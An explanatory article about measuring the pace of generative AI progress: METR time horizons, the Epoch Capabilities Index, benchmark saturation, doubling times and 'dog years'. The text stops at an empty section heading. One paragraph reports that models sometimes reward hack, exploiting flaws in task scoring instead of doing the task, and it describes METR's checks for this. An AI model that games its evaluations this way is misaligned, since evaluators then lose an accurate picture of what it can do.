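# How observers perceive and forecast the pace of generative AI progress

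## What does it mean to say that AI is advancing fast?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from existing text, images, sound or computer code and produces new material of the same kinds. Most of the systems that have made news since 2022 are also general-purpose. The same model can summarise a contract, draw a picture and repair a program, whereas many older AI systems did one job, such as ranking search results or playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. A frontier model is therefore one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and it may no longer be one a year later.

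When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public met generative AI as a chatbot that answered typed questions. Coding assistants of that period suggested a line or completed a function. Developers then trained "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and connected models to tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a memory. These changes led to agents, which are AI models that use such tools to work through a task in many steps. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) describes how a coding agent of late 2026 can take an instruction, edit several files, run the tests and submit the result for review, while other agents work on other tasks for the same developer. Some agents now keep track of a job over several days and direct more specialised agents, according to *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*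 (2026), a summary by the Japanese trade outlet @IT of the annual report from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where developers store and share code.

That is a large change for four years, but it is harder to say whether it is a fast one. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that the most important thing to understand about AI was "how fast it is moving". The remark includes no unit or comparison, and it leaves unclear what is moving.

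### Capability, reliability, use and economic effect

"Progress" in AI can refer to four things. Capability is what a model can do at its best. Reliability is how consistently it does it across repeated attempts and varied conditions. Use is how many people have adopted the system at work and how much of their work they use it for. Deployment means giving a system to people who depend on its results. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, costs, wages and jobs. Software is the field with the most data on all four, and they have moved at visibly different speeds there.

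*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a study that measured software engineering and related research tasks by how long they would take a human. Between January and August 2025, the length of tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours, a threefold rise within seven months. Newer models have gone well past that.

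Even for the same systems on the same kind of work, the length of task they can complete depends on how reliably they must succeed. In the 2025 evaluations that Bengio and colleagues describe, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but four times in five only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Many professional settings would require a higher success rate than that.

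A rougher indicator for late 2026 is how often a project's maintainers accept ("merge") pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. @IT reports that in February 2026 maintainers merged 83% of the pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. By September the agents' share had risen to 90%, while the others stayed at about 86%. That is an improvement of only seven percentage points, and a merge doesn't show that the code kept working. Developers may also simply have learned which jobs to give an agent.

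Use has climbed far more steeply. For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, which sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers. In May–July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most popular agent, used by 39% of developers, up from 18% in January. Tom's Hardware reported in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) that agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and over 40% in September.

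Figures from individual companies point in the same direction. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*; human developers review it. These percentages cover only Google's new code, though people often cite them as if they described programming in general. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest figure it gives comes from a survey by the software firm Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

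The economic effect is the hardest of the four to see. The Finnish trade site ETN reports in *Microsoftin data* that Microsoft counted a 28-fold rise in agent-related pull requests over ten months. Microsoft's report also cites US labour-market data showing that the number of software developers grew by 8.5% in 2025, to about 2.2 million. Headcount is a crude measure, because it might have grown faster without AI and employers may react with a delay. Productivity studies, most of which predate the current agents, have mixed results. Bengio and colleagues cite some in which developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster and one in which experienced programmers using AI took 19% longer on complex work.

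One person can say that AI programming has advanced quickly and another that it has barely affected the labour market, and both may be right, because they are talking about different quantities. A new model can raise capability on the day of its release, but habits, contracts and regulations take longer to change. Bengio and colleagues note that after an AI system matches doctors' accuracy in research, it often takes another three to five years before hospitals use it widely.

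### Level, rate and acceleration

Even with the quantity settled, "fast" can refer to its current level, its rate (how much it changes in a given time) or its acceleration (how much the rate changes). For example, GitHub counted 5.2 billion pushes (uploads of code changes, by people or agents) in 2024, 6.7 billion in 2025 and 17.9 billion in the year to September 2026, according to figures reproduced in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026). The level is 17.9 billion. The rate rose from 1.5 billion a year to 11.2 billion a year, and this more than sevenfold increase is the acceleration.

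In everyday talk, people often don't distinguish between level, rate and acceleration. "It can write a whole application" describes a level, and we can't infer a rate from it unless we also know what was possible a year before. Progress can also be fast without accelerating, like a car moving at constant speed on a motorway. The number of pushes measures activity, not how much of the code was worth writing.

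### Linear growth, exponential growth and doubling time

Growth is linear when a quantity increases by the same amount in every period, and exponential when it is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a model can handle a one-hour task today. If the length of task it can handle grows by one hour every four months, it reaches four hours after a year and ten hours after three years. If the length instead doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours after a year and 512 after three. Both cases reach two hours at the first four-month mark, which is one reason people find it hard to tell early on which kind of growth they are watching.

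The usual unit for exponential growth is the doubling time, the time that the quantity takes to double. To turn it into a yearly factor, count how many doublings fit into twelve months and multiply by two that many times. A doubling every 4 months gives three doublings a year, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A doubling every 7 months gives 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, and 2 to the power of 1.7 is about 3.3. The difference between 4 and 7 months sounds modest, but it compounds:

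| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | × 8 | × 64 | × 512 |
| 7 months | × 3.3 | × 11 | × 35 |
| 24 months | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 2.8 |

The last row is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is a useful comparison because it was the standard example of rapid technical progress for decades. But doubling times measure only rates of growth. Transistors per chip and hours of programming work are different quantities, so a doubling of one is not necessarily as large an advance as a doubling of the other.

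Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent multiplying by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than adding the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4), as on an ordinary axis. A quantity that doubles every four months therefore rises by the same distance every four months, and its points lie on a straight line. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is y = y₀ × 2^(t/d). Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + (t/d) × log 2, which is a straight line in t. The shorter the doubling time d, the steeper the line.

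Exponential growth always accelerates in absolute terms, because each doubling adds more than the one before, even though the percentage growth rate stays constant. Someone who says that AI progress "is accelerating" may mean only this kind of growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Or they may mean that the doubling time is getting shorter, which would bend the line upwards. The second claim is much stronger and needs separate evidence.

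The apparent speed also depends on the period measured. Tom's Hardware gives GitHub's monthly number of commits (saved code changes) as 1.4 billion in April 2026, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. The August and September figures imply a doubling time of about three weeks, while the April and September figures imply about two months. September's total was five or six times that of a year earlier (Kumari and Tom's Hardware differ), which implies a doubling time of about five months. All three calculations are correct, so someone who makes a claim about speed without giving start and end dates can pick any of them.

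### Benchmarks, saturation and verifiable tasks

Commits are easy to count, but to measure capability researchers need a test. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. Some measures combine many tests into one index, or convert results into the length of task that a model can handle. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 article gives two results that show how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the measure. During that year, leading systems went from about 5% correct to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they went from about 75% to 85%.

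Progress was faster on the exam when measured in percentage points gained (20, against 10 on GPQA Diamond), but faster on GPQA Diamond when measured by the proportion of errors removed. The share of wrong answers fell from 25% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, a drop of two fifths, and from 95% to 75% on the exam, a drop of about one fifth.

Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%, so no benchmark score can grow exponentially for long. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score too high for it to separate them. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading models scored over 90% on a well-known set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, which left little room for a better model to stand out. A flat line at the top of such a chart is not evidence that models have stopped improving, because the test lacks questions hard enough to show further gains.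 Researchers then write a harder test on which scores start low again, so the same models can look weak only a month later.

Many benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically. For example, it can run tests on a program or compare a sum with the right answer. Advice on reorganising a hospital has no such check, and its quality may take years to show. Developers also train models on verifiable tasks, by rewarding them whenever their output passes an objective check, such as a test of whether a proof is correct. The work that is easiest to measure is therefore also among the easiest to train for, and other work may not improve as fast.

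### Probabilistic and median forecasts

Most predictions about the future of AI are probabilistic. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event, such as "20% by 2030", instead of a yes or no. A single forecast like this is hard to prove wrong, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many predictions. If she is accurate, about a fifth of the events she gave a 20% chance should have happened.

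The median is the middle value when all the values are in order. If five people expect some milestone in 2028, 2029, 2032, 2045 and 2080, the median is 2032. The average is almost 2043, because the one late answer pulls it up. A single forecaster can also have a median, which is the date by which she thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. If her median is 2032, she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will happen later, possibly decades later, or never.

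A median can also hide differences between groups. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

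Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts about whether AI progress up to 2030 will stall, slow down, continue or speed up. Some observers think growth is exponential, will stay so for years, and may get faster once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Others accept many of the same measurements but expect progress to level off, or expect AI's reliability at work and its effect on the economy to lag far behind its test scores.

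## How fast has AI progressed by the available measurements?

The most widely cited measure of AI's pace is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart closely. METR relies mainly on philanthropic funding. The big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, and it helps test their models. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

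METR set out to compare models of very different ability. A 2019 model would score about zero on a test hard enough for a current model, and the current model would get nearly full marks on a test at the 2019 model's level, so neither test would show how far apart they are. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that ordinary benchmarks are little help in forecasting, because nobody has written the tests that would challenge the models of 2027 or 2035.

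### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's 2025 announcement of the paper, published under the same title, explains that task length was chosen because agents seemed to fail more because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step.

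The method starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* divides the original suite of 170 into 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST that take roughly one minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. One long task is to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. People needed 23 hours and 37 minutes for it on average, according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

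METR then pays people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a quality check took.

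Next, the models attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it, and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Models usually succeed on the shortest tasks, fail on the longest and have mixed results in between. METR summarises this pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve, with p as the chance of success on a task of length t, is

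p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

For example, METR's original measurements gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Bengio and colleagues put the 80% horizon of that summer's best systems at about 25 minutes. Together, these figures give a b of roughly 0.8. The same curve projects a 95% horizon of a little under four minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

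A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

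### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis, and the slope of the line through the leading models gives the doubling time. The table shows some of the models that have led the chart. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

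| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
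| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon for each sample. A wide interval means the estimate depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

The rows in the table weren't all measured the same way. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January suite. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes at the start of January, when one of the method's developers discussed it on AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and 5 hours 20 minutes by the end of the month. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions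 on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less, so the table slightly overstates the rise up to Opus 4.5.

The last row is the least certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the work-week figure for Astra from the news site The Information.

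METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and on the tasks:

| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds the 196 days to seven months, the figure in its 2025 paper. Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, 7-fold if every 131 days and 17-fold if every 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, describes the newer pace as tenfold growth a year. It adds that METR's 2025 paper had already suggested, based on only six data points, that the horizon might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024.

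The doubling times in each column get shorter towards the bottom, which suggests that progress sped up around 2024. But they are also shorter in the right-hand column than in the left for the same years, because of the choice of tasks. On the January suite, the two versions of GPT-4 that METR tested scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time for the period since 2024 by 20 days.

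For the November update, Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is close to tenfold growth a year. This falls between the 89 and 131 days in the January table. Because the suite has changed again, the increase from 89 days doesn't show that progress has slowed since January. The main figure in METR's original paper was seven months, though some news reports give the pace on its original chart as "every four months". Comparing the November figure with those reports doesn't show that progress has sped up.

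Two points on the chart are not enough to give a rate. If Opus 4.5 managed 5 hours 20 minutes and Astra manages 40 hours ten months later, the doubling time is 3.4 months. Even if Astra's figure were exact, the doubling time would be 2.6 months using the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.5 and 5.8 months using the upper end.

### How far to trust the horizon

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated the times for the rest. A curve can be fitted precisely only if the model can do some tasks and not others, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Its interval therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

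*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as calling the measurement "extremely noisy". His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours (probably the value before the March correction) to eight or 20. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

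The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. Without timing anyone, METR may have to estimate how long the longest tasks take, and the newest models' horizons fall in that range.

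Witkin's main complaint is about the people whose times METR recorded. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, primarily through its employees' professional networks. The original chart used 286 successful attempts by these engineers on 97 tasks, about three per task. METR paid them by the hour, which Witkin argues gave them a reason to work slowly. But they also earned bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully, so it isn't obvious which incentive was stronger.

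METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but for a different reason. Its testers started each task without knowing the project or its code, which a professional would already know. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that a specialist in a task may be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. METR also averages only the successful times, which biases the average downward because it leaves out people who gave up, and people probably give up more often on long tasks.

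Such errors affect the level much more than the rate. If every recorded time is double the true one, a rise from two hours to 16 is really a rise from one hour to eight, which is still three doublings. The doubling time is wrong only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. If the two-hour figure were right but the 16-hour figure should have been eight, there would have been two doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time would be 50% longer. METR has timed only five of the longest tasks, so it can't rule out an error of this kind.

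Models can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR checks its runs for this using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. For the January revision, METR also removed 15 tasks and modified 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to hack.

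These checks are less useful against memorised answers. Witkin reports that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which were probably in models' training data. HCAST groups tasks with a common structure into families, and METR used 46 of these. Witkin identified 35 of them and found that the solutions were public for 11, while for another ten only the tasks were public. Marcus and Davis, however, praise the care taken in assembling the collection and note that most of the problems are unpublished. Both can be true. A model that has memorised some solutions will look more capable than it is, but nobody has shown how much of the upward trend memorisation explains.

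Marcus and Davis object to the vertical axis. They argue that one could put together a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that takes 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. If so, its four-minute horizon depends on METR's choice of tasks as much as on GPT-4. The January revision partly supports them, since GPT-4's horizon fell when METR changed the tasks. METR doesn't claim that one number covers all work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The objection is strong against statements such as "AI can now do anything a person can do in 12 hours" but weaker against the trend, because METR gave the models it compared the same tasks and the newer ones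 still did far better.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. According to its 2025 paper, a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and the environment stays static while the agent works. METR rated the tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, and no model then available succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The result covers only models from early 2025 and earlier, so it isn't a guide to what agents can do now, but METR still says its tasks are much cleaner than real work.

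In May 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to have exceeded the chart's range, Marcus said in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. That supports the measured rate of progress, but it doesn't answer Marcus's point that the bar is low. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. Marcus also noted that the task suite still had plenty of room at 80%. Four hours is well inside the range where METR has many tasks, so the 80% chart was probably the better guide for the models of early 2026.

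### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart relies on one suite of tasks, most of them in software. The research institute Epoch AI takes a broader approach with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Simple averaging would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and 60% on a hard test can be worth more than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI's statistical model therefore estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the score as

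score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models took both tests. School examiners use similar statistics to compare pupils who sat different papers.

ECI scores can't be compared in percentage terms, because the predicted score depends only on the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. A model at 160 is therefore not 14% more capable than one at 140, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

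It is also unclear whether every ECI point represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that words such as "exponential" or "big leap" make sense only on a scale where each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. He finds no measure of AI capability that meets this condition. If he is right, the ECI can rank models, but a ten-point gain in 2026 may not be as large an advance as a ten-point gain in 2024.

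Epoch AI estimates that the leading score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about OpenAI's November report on its research. The two estimates use different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the difference between them is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

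METR's chart seemed to jump in early 2026 with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but Marcus pointed to a graph by Naam on which Mythos was close to the existing ECI trend. Either AI's software skills were improving faster than its other skills, or METR's suite no longer had tasks that could measure the new models precisely. Both explanations are reasons not to read the jump as a sudden acceleration of AI in general.

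### How long a benchmark lasts

An index of this kind needs a steady supply of new tests, because saturated ones no longer help to rank the leaders.

Lee tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing scores 25%. When researchers published the test in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, followed by smaller gains to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. By Lee's figures, the top score on its successor, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% when the test began in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

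FrontierMath followed the same pattern, but faster. It consists of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models went from solving about 10% of them to about 25% during 2025. Its hardest section, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43, or 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

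Tier 4 thus lasted about 14 months. The two scores are from different sets of problems, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of improvement. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers that the faulty key marked wrong. But errors in two fifths of the problems can't account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI agents can fix real problems in open-source software, using a program to test each fix. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year to December 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The Decoder reported that OpenAI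 wanted to retire the benchmark, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

These two faults push the score in opposite directions. The audit found faulty tests in at least 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a flawless programmer could lose up to 16 points from these alone. A model that has seen the published fixes can gain points without any skill. The climb from 4.4% to 72% is too large for the faulty tests to explain. But at the high scores reached by 2026, nobody can tell how much of a further rise comes from better programming and how much from familiarity with the test, so the latest gains are weak evidence of progress.

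### What the measures jointly support

The time horizon and the ECI can serve as a rough check on each other. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a rise of 16.4 points means it doubles every 3.7 months. Both are near the 3.6 months reported for METR's November update, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the five-point rule comes from METR's own horizons. Linear growth on the ECI can describe the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale.

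A more cautious estimate uses the ends of METR's intervals. In the slowest case, the horizon rose from 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 46-fold rise in 35 months, or one doubling every 6.3 months. In the fastest case, it rose from 1.6 minutes to 66 hours, doubling about every three months. There is good evidence that the horizon on METR's kind of task has doubled about twice a year or faster since GPT-4. It is less certain that the doubling time has shortened, because the choice of tasks changes the estimated doubling time by weeks.

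All these figures come mainly from verifiable tasks. If AI improves more slowly on other work, METR's suite, FrontierMath and SWE-bench would all miss it, so their agreement wouldn't rule it out. METR has begun to test for this. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in its November update. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Neither result can be used to calculate a doubling time, because neither has a series of earlier results to compare it with.

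## Are comparisons such as "dog years" accurate?

People outside the field are more likely to hear AI progress described in "dog years" than in doubling times. The comparison means that one year in AI brings as much change as seven ordinary years. People made the same comparison about the internet in the 1990s.

### From "dog years" to "AI time"

Nobody seems to know who first compared internet years to dog years. The sociologist Barry Wellman (2009), in *origins of "an internet year is like a dog year"*, asked two academic mailing lists for the source because a journal editor wanted a citation. One subscriber suggested that Wellman quote his own 2001 article in *Science*, which was the only academic source the subscriber had ever come across.

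Jai (2009), replying under the same subject line, listed older examples. The earliest is from the newsletter *Netsurfer Focus* of 15 July 1996, whose writer introduced the comparison with "It's been said", so it was already in circulation. In July 1997 a columnist in the Atlanta business press used it to argue that a three-year plan was unreasonable. In 1999 a marketing executive, Deb Goldstein, used it to explain how three years could make someone an expert in e-mail marketing. Another of Wellman's correspondents had found a different ratio, four to one, in a saying that three months on the internet equal a normal year.

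Some people used the related phrase "internet time" for the same four-to-one ratio, but others attached no number to it. ACSAC's *What is "Internet Time"?*, a slide from a computer security conference of about 1997, calls it a "catchy term" for the apparently ever faster release of new products. Cusumano and Yoffie's *Competing On Internet Time* (1998), a business book about the browser company Netscape and its fight with Microsoft, used it for a way of running a company that involved moving rapidly into new products and markets and staying flexible. *Software Development on Internet Time*, an article adapted from the book, describes program managers who kept revising a product's specification while developers experimented with its features, so the document was complete only when the project ended. Kim (1999) reviewed the book that December for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*,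 under the headline *Internet Time as History*.

There is no documented first use of "dog years" for generative AI either. The early phrases that can be dated and attributed are vaguer. *A year's a long time in generative AI* (Dale, 2024) reviewed ChatGPT's first year in November 2023. As the article went to press, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, and he was back by Tuesday. Dale changed "a year" to "a weekend" in response. No model had improved over that weekend, so "a long time" referred to the amount of news.

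In the mid-2025 TechRadar article *We're all on AI time now*, the technology journalist Lance Ulanoff proposed an "AI Model Law", under which the capabilities of generative models double every three months. He gave no measurements to support it and wrote that he had known it "intuitively for months".

### Testing the seven-to-one ratio

Taken literally, "dog years" means that AI changes about seven times as fast as something else, and that the ratio stays the same. The something else is usually left open. Moore's law is the obvious candidate, with a doubling of transistor counts every 24 months, and METR's time horizon can stand for AI. Dividing 24 months by METR's doubling time gives the ratio:

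| METR estimate | Doubling time | Ratio to Moore's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 suite, models since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 6.7 |
| January 2026 suite, models since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 |
| Original 2025 paper | 7 months | 3.4 |

People can support the phrase "dog years" by choosing the November figure, or argue that it exaggerates by choosing the figure from 2025.

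Transistors and task length share no unit, so the ratio depends on how we express each of them, and a more precise doubling time would not change that. If the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size doubles every 24 months, the number along one edge doubles only every 48 months, because doubling it along both edges would quadruple the total. Counting along the edge gives a ratio of 13 instead of 6.7 for the same chips and AI models. On the AI side, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a roughly steady number of points a year, so it has no fixed doubling time to divide by. The table does support a narrower claim, that METR's time horizon has doubled several times as often as transistor counts do under Moore's law.

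The constant seven-to-one ratio doesn't hold for dogs either. According to the American Kennel Club's *How to calculate dog years to human years*, the rule has been popular since the 1950s and seems to come from dividing a human lifespan of about 70 years by a dog's of about 10. In 2020 researchers compared chemical changes to DNA that accumulate with age in dogs and humans. Science News' *Calculating a dog's age in human years is harder than you think* gives their formula for converting a dog's age to human years, which is to multiply the natural logarithm of the dog's age by 16 and add 31. This makes a one-year-old dog about 31 in human years, a four-year-old 53 and a ten-year-old 68, so the ratio falls from 31 to about 7. The study covered 104 dogs, all Labradors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Calculate Your Dog's Age With This New, Improved Formula*.

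### Moore's law as a yardstick

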